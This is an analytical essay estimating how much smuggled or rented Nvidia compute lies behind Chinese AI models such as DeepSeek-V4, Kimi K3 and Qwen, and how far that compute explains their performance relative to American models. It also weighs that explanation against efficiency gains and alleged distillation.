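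These are upper limits for a 90-day run. If ByteDance used two thirds of the Aolani chips for its apps, the remaining 12,000 could still perform 24 times as many operations as training V3 took.

The assumed utilization is a modest source of error. Even when an H100 does nothing but multiply matrices, it reaches only 70–75% of its peak, according to benchmarks that Blablová and Rahman cite. A real run also loses time moving data, waiting for slower chips and restarting after failures. At 25% to 45% utilization, the 5,000 B200s perform 2.4 to 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A mistaken chip count can easily change the result by much more.

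Peak speed also depends on the number format, because chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit numbers as in 16-bit. Blablová and Rahman list 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the B200. At that speed, a B200 is worth 2.3 H100s instead of 2.5, which lowers the worked example to 3.1 × 10²⁵. ChinaTalk lists 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the same chip, more than twice what the 16-bit figure implies. That is probably its 4-bit speed, and using it as the 8-bit speed would double the answer.

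Developers use the formula to plan their models. The team behind A.X K2, part of the South Korean government's program for national AI models, had 512 B200s for about 70 days. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the team calculated how many operations that allowed and then chose a design to fit. At 35% utilization, the budget was about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, four fifths of what V3 took, so 512 GPUs were enough to train a model with 688 billion parameters.

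### Calculating from the model

If a lab publishes enough about the model, an outsider can estimate the final training run without knowing anything about the chips:

operations in the final run ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Most large Chinese models are mixtures of experts, so the network contains many separate blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones that process a given token. For each token, an active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations, so training takes about six operations per active parameter per token.

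V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To perform that many in 2.788 million GPU-hours, the H800s had to average 33% of their 16-bit peak. That is a normal rate, so the disclosed hours are consistent with the model's disclosed size and training data.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the same information for the successor, which comes in two versions. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴. Headlines usually give total parameters, which for V4-Pro is 1.6 trillion. Using the total instead of the active count would make the estimate 33 times too high.

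The result limits how much hidden compute the final run could have used, because the number of operations depends on the model and its data. Smuggled B200s could finish V4-Pro's run sooner than H800s, but they would perform about the same 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. At 35% utilization, 5,000 H800s would finish the run in 65 days, and Chinese customers lawfully bought an estimated 116,000 of them. Even the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have trained both V4 models in about six and a half months, and more than a year passed between V3 and V4. DeepSeek didn't need hidden compute for V4's final runs, though it may have used some.

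The national total doesn't help determine what one lab could have trained. If all of China's hidden compute could work as one perfect cluster, it would complete V4-Pro's final training run in about five hours.

The rule is approximate because it leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as texts get longer, so labs train mostly on shorter texts. Moonshot, for example, started K3 on passages of 8,000 and 64,000 tokens and extended them to a million only late in training, according to *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026). A false token count would be a bigger problem. Anyone can download V4 and count its parameters, but only DeepSeek knows how much text the model was trained on.

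### Work outside the final run

The six-times rule leaves out the compute used for experiments, failed runs, reinforcement learning, and writing or filtering training data with existing models. DeepSeek said at the time that its figure of 2.788 million GPU hours for V3 also left out earlier research and experiments.

A lab with 20,000 H100e would have 175 million GPU-hours a year. The two V4 models would take about 10 million of those at 35% utilization, or 6%. If the lab used half of its chips to serve users, nearly 80 million hours would remain for other work, and using them wouldn't change the published parameter and token counts. Most of a lab's hidden compute could therefore go into research that outsiders have no way to measure. That research may even reduce the compute used in the final run, because experiments help a lab find a design that needs fewer operations.

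Reinforcement learning has become a large part of this work. For V4, DeepSeek used it to train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use, then trained a single model to imitate them. 许 reports that Moonshot created 51 million sandboxes while training and evaluating K3. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a model can install software, edit files and run tests. The sandboxes spent up to 98% of their time waiting for the model, so the GPUs running the model did most of the computing.

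Moonshot hasn't published the GPU time, but a rough calculation shows it could be substantial. Suppose K3 wrote an average of 100,000 tokens in each sandbox, 5 trillion in all, and then learned from them. Learning from them would take about 15% as many operations as the main run, which trained on 33 trillion tokens. Writing them would take only 5% as many, but GPUs write slowly because they spend most of the time waiting for memory. If utilization fell from 35% to 5%, writing would take 36% as much GPU time as the main run. Writing and learning together would take about half as much GPU time as the main run, or more if the sandbox sessions were longer.

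ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino allowed about 50 million H100e-hours a year for experiments outside production runs across the whole country, a sixth of his total for training. That figure is little more than a guess, and one lab with 20,000 H100e could use that much by itself.

Some of the compute behind a Chinese model may come from another company's chips. If a lab trains on answers from an American model, a practice called distillation, the American company's GPUs produced that part of the training data.

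### What the labs have disclosed

Of the leading Chinese developers' 2026 models, V4 has the most complete data for an estimate. For the others, the table uses V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens where the token count is missing, and estimates missing active parameter counts from the 3.1–3.7% of parameters that V4-Pro and K3 activate for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations in the final run | Days on 5,000 H100e |
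|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 65 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 138 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 74–90 billion (assumed) | 33 trillion (assumed) | 1.5–1.8 × 10²⁵ | 97–119 |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.5, unreleased | About 3 trillion | 92–112 billion (assumed) | 33 trillion (assumed) | 1.8–2.2 × 10²⁵ | 122–149 |

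The figures in the last three rows would double if the labs used twice as many tokens. At the assumed token counts, a cluster of only 2,000 B200s (5,000 H100e) could complete any of these runs in five months. K3's run would take two and a half years on about 760 H100s, the threshold in the US rule of November 2026.

DeepSeek's description of V4 contains few clues about which chips it used. Some of the code relies on a memory-sharing feature that Nvidia introduced with the Hopper generation, but H800s, H20s and Blackwells all have it, so it doesn't distinguish lawful chips from smuggled ones. Li (2026) writes in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to make Huawei's Ascend 950 the main training chip for its next model. Their partnership has so far covered inference, which suggests that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia GPUs. The unproven press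 report alleged that DeepSeek had several thousand smuggled Blackwells, and 3,000 to 8,000 of these chips could have completed V4-Pro's final run in 16 to 43 days.

Moonshot published K3's design but not the number or type of GPUs, the training tokens or the GPU-hours, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (2026). 腾讯科技 guesses that Moonshot has several thousand Hopper-class GPUs but no large installation of Nvidia's newest linked systems. That guess is consistent with the table, since the six months between K2.5 and K3 were long enough for a 138-day run on 5,000 H100e.

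The chips Moonshot names are not a reliable guide to what it trained on. James (2026), in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*, concluded from the company's disclosures that it used Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market and GPUs from an unnamed second vendor. But 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, describes the second vendor's GPUs, along with Nvidia's H200 and L20, as hardware for testing K3's ability to write efficient GPU code. Such a test needs only a few GPUs.

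Moonshot published its technical report on July 27, 2026, when hardly any licensed H200s had reached China, so it probably had access to some abroad or through an operator in China that had bought them unofficially. Chinese financing filings describe an arrangement with such an operator, but Moonshot disputes this.

Better evidence comes from people familiar with Moonshot. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3's development, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Reuters' sources said that Moonshot trains on rented compute and looks abroad first, according to 陳's *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026). They expected its next model, K4, to slip to mid-2027 and doubted that compute inside China could make up the shortfall. All of this comes from unnamed insiders, but two news organizations reported it, and Moonshot's plans changed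 after the US rule took effect. It has rented more compute in Europe and reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia.

At the price per chip in Tencent's Japanese contract, $150 million would pay for about 1,900 B200s, which is nearly the 5,000 H100e in the table, so the cancelled deal alone might have been enough to train another K3. Reuters' sources estimated that without foreign compute, the time between Moonshot's major models would grow from six months to a year or more. If training time is inversely proportional to compute, about half or more of Moonshot's training compute was abroad. This estimate is rough, since K4 may be larger than K3 and Moonshot may find other chips. But K3 is the clearest case of hidden compute behind a leading Chinese model, and the evidence for rented chips is stronger than the evidence for smuggled ones.

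Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 and missed that date. It hoped to finish training by the end of the year, but one of Reuters' sources said the new limits on compute could push the release into 2027. The source also blamed American companies' increasingly effective defenses against distillation, so the delay is only a rough measure of how much foreign compute Zhipu lost. In the meantime, the company released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with about 750 billion parameters.

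Less is known about Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Its total parameters allow only the rough estimate in the table, and earlier reports that Alibaba trained its leading models in Southeast Asia didn't say how many chips it used. ByteDance and Tencent have said they planned to keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman, so a new Nvidia lease is more likely to add to their training compute. By November 2026, several large internet companies had also each received about 10,000 licensed H200s, which could perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Chinese models from 2027 may rely more on lawful chips than K3 did.

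### Do the labs understate their compute?

Corvino multiplied V3's disclosed hours by 1.5 because he thinks Chinese labs have strong reasons to underreport, since a low figure makes their engineers look efficient and draws less attention from the officials who enforce export controls.

Adjusting by a factor of 1.5 is hard to defend for V3's final run. The number of operations follows from the parameters and tokens, so if the run had taken 1.5 times the reported hours, the chips would have achieved only 22% of their 16-bit peak. That is possible, but it would be poor performance for a team that wrote its own low-level code to keep GPUs busy. A large understatement would more likely be in the token count, which outsiders can't check. But for a lab's total compute, a factor of 1.5 may be far too low, because a truthful account of the final run can leave out most of the compute the lab used.

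Labs' complaints of shortage are partly open to the same suspicion. Moonshot (月之暗面) said in *Kimi K3开放日* (2026) that it had built K3 with compute that was "not ample" and with about 2.5 times the efficiency of its earlier models. The company benefits from appearing to do a lot with little. Its suspension of new subscriptions is more convincing evidence of a shortage, because it turned away paying customers when interest was highest. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) attributed the suspension to surging demand and a lack of compute.

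Outside evidence also points to a real shortage. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) estimates that China's AI buildout is only 15–20% the size of American investment, even though it expects Chinese spending to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs and will probably rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, if not 2027. Switching has taken a lot of work, because DeepSeek's engineers have had to adapt much of their software to Huawei's chips. But DeepSeek is switching partly because of political pressure to use Chinese hardware, so the switch does not by itself prove a shortage.

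A lab can be short of compute and still have more than it admits. Moonshot had to turn away customers in the same month that it released a model that, according to the insiders, was trained largely on chips abroad. A shortage shows that a lab wants more compute than it has, as most AI developers do, but it doesn't show how much the lab has.

### Training on smuggled chips

Smuggled GPUs compute the same way as legally bought ones, but a lab usually gets less training out of them. Without Nvidia's service, the operator needs its own spare parts and engineers who can diagnose faults. Suppose 5% of the GPUs in a 5,000-GPU cluster fail each year. About 60 would fail during a 90-day run, and each failure can halt the whole run until someone swaps in a spare and reloads the last saved state. The run would lose about 3% of its time if each halt lasted an hour, and about a third if each lasted half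 a day.

Buyers on the gray market also have to take what dealers can get, which often means several models of GPU. In a simple setup, every chip gets an equal share of the work, and the fast ones wait for the slow ones at each step. If a lab adds 1,000 A100s to 1,000 H100s this way, all 2,000 run at the A100's speed and do the work of only 640 H100s, less than the 1,000 H100s would do alone. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but this complicates the software and still loses some speed. Chinese developers have already trained frontier models on mixtures of A100s, H100s, H800s and H20s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* (2026).

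Small lots of GPUs are a problem mainly because they make training slow. According to 腾讯科技, K3's parameters would fit in the memory of just over 70 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and about a thousand of these GPUs could train it. But a thousand H100s would need almost two years to process 33 trillion tokens. A small lot is enough for a smaller model. The 592 B300s that allegedly entered China in the Taiwan case could repeat V3's final training run in about 75 days if they were all in one cluster.

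The largest schemes avoided most of these difficulties. The Supermicro defendants allegedly moved about 16,000 GPUs to China within weeks, in complete servers from one manufacturer. A data center operator that received a third of them could have built a cluster big enough to train any model in the table and rented it to a lab. Poor maintenance might lower utilization from 35% to 25%, which would extend a 65-day run to 91 days.

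Insiders described renting Blackwells abroad as costly and awkward, and Tom's Hardware notes that tenants may have to wait for capacity and can do little to customize the systems. But a tenant with a large reserved cluster gets GPUs of one kind on a working network, with Nvidia's service. An H100e of rented compute is therefore more likely than an H100e of smuggled compute to have gone into a leading lab's final training run. Scattered smuggled chips are better suited to experiments and inference.

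## How much strong performance hidden compute can explain

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and, much more speculatively, o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. Gaps like this lead observers to suspect that a Chinese lab has hidden chips, better methods or stolen technology. Apparent overperformance expresses the size of the surprise as a ratio:

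apparent overperformance = compute that equally capable models usually needed ÷ compute the lab seems to have used

For R1 the ratio is 10. If the lab used more compute than it seemed to, part of the surprise disappears. The rest is the residual:

residual = apparent overperformance ÷ hidden-compute factor

The hidden-compute factor is a lab's true compute divided by the compute that observers credited it with. For China as a whole, smuggled and rented chips raise the total to about 2.1 times the visible stock, or 3.5 times at the high end of the estimates. If a model seems 10 times too efficient, correcting for a factor of 2.1 leaves it 4.8 times too efficient, and correcting for 3.5 leaves it 2.9 times too efficient. Only a factor of 10 would explain the whole gap. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the gap should be measured on a logarithmic scale, where 2.1 covers about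 a third of a tenfold gap and 3.5 covers slightly more than half.

The national factor is only a proxy for an individual lab's factor, which is the one that matters. That factor is 1 for a lab that rented no offshore compute and bought no smuggled GPUs, but it could be 5 or more for a small lab with a large lease abroad.

Both compute figures also have to cover the same work. If the American figure includes experiments and the Chinese one covers only the final training run, the ratio will look very large even if both labs are equally efficient.

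The compute estimate for the American model is often the less certain of the two. Epoch AI's estimate for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and spent little on further training. If o1 took half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, R1's ratio falls to 5 even without any hidden chips. If it took twice as much, the ratio rises to 20.

### Converting compute into months

A lab that reaches a given ability later than its rivals needs less compute to do so, because training methods and data have improved in the meantime. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a lab with 2.1 times the compute can do today what it would otherwise have to wait about 8 months for. A factor of 3.5 is worth about 14 months. The general formula is:

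months = 12 × log(compute factor) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this result alongside a similar threefold figure from *The Price of Progress* (2025) and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The three figures agree less than they seem to, because *The Price of Progress* measured the falling cost of running open models, not the compute needed to train them.

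Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put models that had taken different tests on a single scale. Its main method gives a gain of about sixfold a year, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 survey of the evidence for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess is tenfold once all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

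| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the rate | Worth of 2.1 times the compute | Worth of 3.5 times the compute | Worth of 2.1 times, if American training compute also triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Epoch AI's older study, rounded | 8 months | 14 months | 4 months |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 5 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 4 months | 7 months | 3 months |
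| 60× | MIRI | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months |

The last column is the right one to compare with a lag behind American models, because American labs gain better methods and more chips at the same time. If efficiency and American compute both triple in a year, effective compute at the frontier grows ninefold, and a factor of 2.1 covers only about four months of that growth. The tripling is an illustrative assumption, but any growth in American compute shortens the time a given factor covers.

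A rate between 6 and 10 has the best support because it reflects newer data and gives some weight to reinforcement learning, but the evidence is still poor. Ho reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's studies found, because that study assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time. That assumption is awkward here, since the ratio is partly meant to test whether Chinese labs have better or worse methods than their rivals.

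Hidden compute could also distort the estimated efficiency rate. MIRI's method relies on the models that seem to have needed the least compute. If a lab understated how much it used, efficiency would appear to improve faster than it did. The same happens if a lab trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers and analysts count only the smaller model's compute.

Extra compute can be more valuable than the table suggests, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an experiment that Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a very small scale, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. If current methods follow this pattern, a lab that doubles its compute also gets more out of the methods it already uses.

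### The measured lag behind American models

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. In a more recent comparison, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The best open-weight models are Chinese.

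The four-month figure may understate the open models' lag. The same comparison puts them 8 points behind on the index. By Epoch AI's measure, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take about seven months. Estimates differ partly because analysts define a lag differently. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that labs release models every few weeks or months and scores rarely match exactly, so an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the nearest American model above or below it, or compare smoothed trends.

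For DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured a lag of about eight months. DeepSeek's own estimate, based on standard reasoning benchmarks, was three to six months. A longer lag makes the model's performance less surprising because the compute needed to reach it has had more time to fall. If that requirement falls tenfold each year, it drops by a factor of 4.6 after eight months, but only 1.8 after three.

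Stanford's AI Index found a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). This gap in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores rise. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

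If the lag is seven months, the last column of the table implies that Chinese labs would be about 10 or 11 months behind without hidden compute. With the high factor of 3.5, they would be 11 to 14 months behind. Hidden compute therefore shortens the lag noticeably, but on these figures Chinese models would be only about a year behind without it, and many observers would still find them surprisingly good.

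### Three models and their final runs

Hidden compute can make a model less surprising in two ways. It can go into the final run, so that the run was larger than it seemed, or into the experiments and reinforcement learning around it. The first possibility is much easier to test. Since outsiders can count the parameters of an open-weight model, a lab could hide compute in the run only by training on more text than it admitted:

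| Model | Stated training text | Text needed to hide a factor of 2.1 | Text needed to hide a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1 | 14.8 trillion tokens | 31 trillion | 148 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens | 69 trillion | 330 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | Not stated; 33 trillion assumed | 69 trillion | 330 trillion |

To match o1's estimated compute, the final training behind DeepSeek-R1 would have had to cover about 180 trillion tokens, 12 times what DeepSeek reported for V3. This would have taken the 2,048 H800s in DeepSeek's stated cluster almost two years. A secret cluster of 15,000 H100s could have done it in three months, so the chip supply doesn't rule out hidden compute. But DeepSeek would have had to hide nine tenths of both its chips and its data, and its published figures show no sign of a discrepancy that large.

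Hidden compute in the final run therefore explains little or none of R1's tenfold ratio. R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, which accounts for a factor of 2.2 at a tenfold yearly gain. The remaining factor of nearly 5 could come from better methods, training on a rival's outputs, or an overestimate of o1.

In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Google have not published the training compute of these models, so outsiders cannot directly compare it with V4-Pro's, but they can make an indirect estimate. V4-Pro's final run took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and V4-Pro was eight months behind, it should have matched an American model trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is close to the guess for the training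 compute of o1, a much older model.

If American models that perform as well as V4-Pro took 10²⁶ operations to train, they used about 10 times as much compute as V4-Pro's reported training run. Eight months of progress would reduce that gap to a factor of 2.2 at the tenfold rate, or 5 at the threefold rate. A national hidden-compute factor of 2.1 would then explain the rest of the gap in the first case and leave a factor of 2.4 unexplained in the second. But the national factor would apply to V4-Pro's final run only if DeepSeek trained on 69 trillion tokens and reported fewer than half of them.

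Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has the most room for hidden compute in its final run, because the estimate for that run, 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, rests on an assumed token count. Estimates of Moonshot's chips also vary widely. 腾讯科技 guessed that it had several thousand Hopper-class GPUs, while The Next Web reports that it arranged to use 20,000 Hopper chips through Alibaba, in an unclear location, and had access to Blackwells through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. The US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented foreign cloud compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

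If the 20,000 chips were H100s or H200s, they could have completed the assumed run in 34 days. An observer who thought Moonshot had only 5,000 such chips would have underestimated its supply by a factor of four, twice the national multiplier. But H20s are also Hopper chips, and 20,000 of them would have taken more than seven months.

Comparing K3 with its predecessor shows how much of its strength came from undisputed compute. *Kimi K2* (2025) lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. At the token count assumed for K3, its training run used about seven times as many. Moonshot also reports that K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. The larger run and the efficiency gain together amount to a 17-fold increase in effective compute in a year. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of that increase came from more operations,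 and the share would still be more than half if K3 had trained on only as much text as K2.

A gain of 2.5 times in a year is also modest, slightly below the threefold rate and well below the newer estimates. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said limited compute "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency," in a speech quoted by Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). By the company's own figure, though, its efficiency improved at about the normal pace, and K3 is strong largely because it is very big. Its size also makes it expensive to run. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, found it cost $0.94 per task, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04 and more than 20 times V4-Pro's $0.04.

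K3's ability may also be less surprising than its launch suggested. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that K3 rivaled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks just ten weeks after Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models when the British and American institutes tested those capabilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). According to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, K3 fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend on a preliminary, unofficial version of Epoch AI's index. An analyst who infers equal ability from a few strong benchmark results will compare K3 with a more capable model and calculate too high a ratio.

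### Experiments and reinforcement learning

An AI lab could use far more hidden compute outside the final training run than in it, because most of a lab's compute goes into experiments. Epoch AI found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more on experiments than on final runs.

Reinforcement learning also takes a growing share of compute. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot trained nine separate teacher models for K3, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot then trained a single model to imitate them. DeepSeek followed a similar plan for V4. If such work adds half as much GPU time as the main run, a ratio of 10 that left it out falls to 6.7. But American labs also do a great deal of reinforcement learning, and if theirs adds the same proportion, the ratio returns to 10.

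Experiments help more indirectly, by reducing the compute needed for the final run. A lab that has secretly doubled its research compute could therefore report the final run's compute honestly and still release a model that looks remarkably efficient.

Nobody has measured how much extra experiments improve efficiency, but a simple example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a lab would normally improve its methods threefold in a year, and hidden GPUs let it work one and a half times as fast. It would then improve them 5.2-fold, which is 1.7 times the improvement it would make without the hidden GPUs. If it would normally improve them tenfold, that extra factor would be 3.2. Both factors are probably too high, because labs learn many improvements from published papers rather than their own experiments, and because doubling the GPUs doesn't double the number of good researchers.

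American labs' much larger compute budgets also limit how much hidden compute can explain. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If hidden compute made the two companies' true total 2.1 times as large, Anthropic would still have had about five times as much. This adjustment may be unnecessary, because spending figures taken from the companies' accounts would already include the rent paid for GPUs abroad.

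For a whole lab, hidden compute can plausibly account for about a factor of two, or perhaps four for Moonshot if the report of 20,000 chips is right. That can explain a significant part of a tenfold gap, but not all of it.

### Does hidden compute explain most of the surprise?

People who think hidden compute explains strong performance can point to K3. Insiders told two news organizations that Moonshot trained it largely on chips abroad, and the US government makes a similar claim. The reported number of chips is several times what outside observers had assumed. K3's scores are roughly in line with the trend for Chinese models, and Moonshot reports only an ordinary gain in efficiency. On this view, K3 performed as expected for a large model trained on a large cluster, and it surprised observers because they had underestimated the cluster.

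Events since November 2026 also support this view. Moonshot's and Zhipu's flagship models, K4 and GLM-5.5, both fell months behind schedule after the US restricted rentals, which suggests that the companies depended on foreign chips.

The opposing side replies that these delays show how much Chinese labs depend on foreign chips, not how efficient their models are. A small fraction of the H800s China bought legally could have completed K3's assumed final run. Foreign clusters let Moonshot do the work sooner and run more experiments alongside it, but they don't explain how a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations produced a model that rivals American ones on important tests.

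The case that hidden compute explains little rests mainly on DeepSeek. Based on the published figures, it could have contributed very little to the final training runs of V3 or V4, and DeepSeek's lawful chips were sufficient for both. Developers elsewhere have also trained large models on modest clusters. South Korea's A.X K2, for example, was trained on 512 B200s, which were enough for roughly a quarter as many operations as V4-Pro's run.

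*K2-Horizon* (2026) is a better comparison because, at its release in November, it was the best or second-best open-weight model on most agentic and coding benchmarks. This open-source model activates only 23 billion parameters per token, fewer than half as many as V4-Pro. If its developers trained it on as much text as V4-Pro, training took about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or a month on 5,000 H100s. Although it scores far lower than GLM-5.2 and the closed models in advanced science, its results make V4's stated compute easier to believe.

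Defenders of the hidden-compute explanation can answer that a later developer has a much easier task. The K2-Horizon team could read DeepSeek's and Moonshot's technical reports, which spared it many of the experiments those labs had to run. The final run takes little compute once someone has found the right recipe, and hidden GPUs would have been used in the search for that recipe. The A.X K2 result is even weaker evidence about ability, since it shows only that a team could finish a run with a modest number of operations.

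This reply is reasonable, but it shifts the claim to the part of the work that is hardest to check. Anyone who makes it must also explain why hidden experiments gave Chinese labs an advantage that American labs, with much larger research budgets, lacked. Ho considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying published ones, and training on rivals' outputs. He finds that only the last clearly favors the lab with less compute, and he doubts that even its several-fold gain covers a tenfold gap.

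Hidden compute probably explains most of the gap between what observers expected of Moonshot and what it delivered with K3. It explains little of the efficiency of the final training runs for DeepSeek's R1 and V4-Pro, though it may have been used for some of the research behind V4. R1 and V4-Pro look less surprising mainly because efficiency improves quickly and the estimates for their American rivals are so uncertain.

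### Inferring theft from a compute mismatch

K3 drew accusations of intellectual property theft after its release (DW, 2026), as earlier Chinese models had. Some of these accusations rest on direct evidence. Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of using 25,000 fake accounts to collect Claude's answers, and Anthropic's own account records can support that claim regardless of how much compute Alibaba had. Other accusations rest on the inference that a lab with so few chips could not have built such a good model honestly.

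Hidden compute weakens the second kind of argument. Suppose an investigator starts out 20% sure that a lab copied a rival, and believes that a tenfold mismatch is five times as likely if it did. Seeing the mismatch should raise the investigator's confidence to 56%. But if many honest labs also show such mismatches because outsiders miss their rented chips, the mismatch might be only 1.5 times as likely if the lab copied, and confidence should rise to just 27%. These numbers are invented, but a mismatch is generally weaker evidence of copying when more honest labs have chips that outsiders miss.

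In this example, the investigator's confidence never falls below the initial 20%. Finding a lab's secret cluster removes a reason to suspect it of copying but isn't evidence that it didn't copy, because a lab can have both hidden chips and a rival's outputs. The Next Web describes K3 as the product of Hopper chips from cloud agreements, Blackwells reached through intermediaries, and alleged copying. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable but gave no evidence. Thezvi thinks copying from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but clearly isn't the whole explanation.

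Training on a rival's outputs would barely affect a compute estimate. Ho suggests that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. That would be only 0.3% of the text that V4-Pro trained on, but the tokens could improve a model considerably. A lab could therefore report its compute honestly and still have trained on a competitor's outputs.

A lab that stole a rival's weights could skip most of the final training run, but the copied model would keep the rival's internal design unless the lab rebuilt it. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, so an American company that suspected theft could compare them with its own. Stolen methods would be much harder to detect, because they would mainly spare the lab experiments. Compute figures alone wouldn't distinguish a lab that stole a method from one that found it using secret GPUs or read about it in a paper.

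A finding that a lab trained on smuggled chips would replace one accusation of wrongdoing with another. Evidence of a large compute lease from before the November 2026 rule would give an innocent explanation for at least part of a mismatch.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Some evidence would help distinguish hidden compute from copying, though most of it is in the hands of landlords, governments or American AI companies.

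| Evidence | What hidden compute would lead one to expect | What copying would lead one to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Lease contracts and invoices | A large cluster in use in the months before release | No more chips than the lab had disclosed |
| Power use at a rented site | Steady heavy use during the training period | No change at that site |
| Records of jobs run on the cluster | Large runs, or many experiments | A normal final run and few experiments |
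| Records of accounts at American AI companies | Ordinary use | Many linked accounts collecting answers before the training |
| The model's range of abilities | Gains across most subjects | Gains mainly where the rival's answers were available |
| Models made after a lease ends | Delays or smaller models | Little change |

Lease records are the most useful of these if they show when the chips started running and which customer used them. They could raise a lab's estimated compute by a known amount, which is needed to calculate the ratio. Records from inside the cluster would be better because they could distinguish training from serving users, but operators rarely monitor their customers' work.

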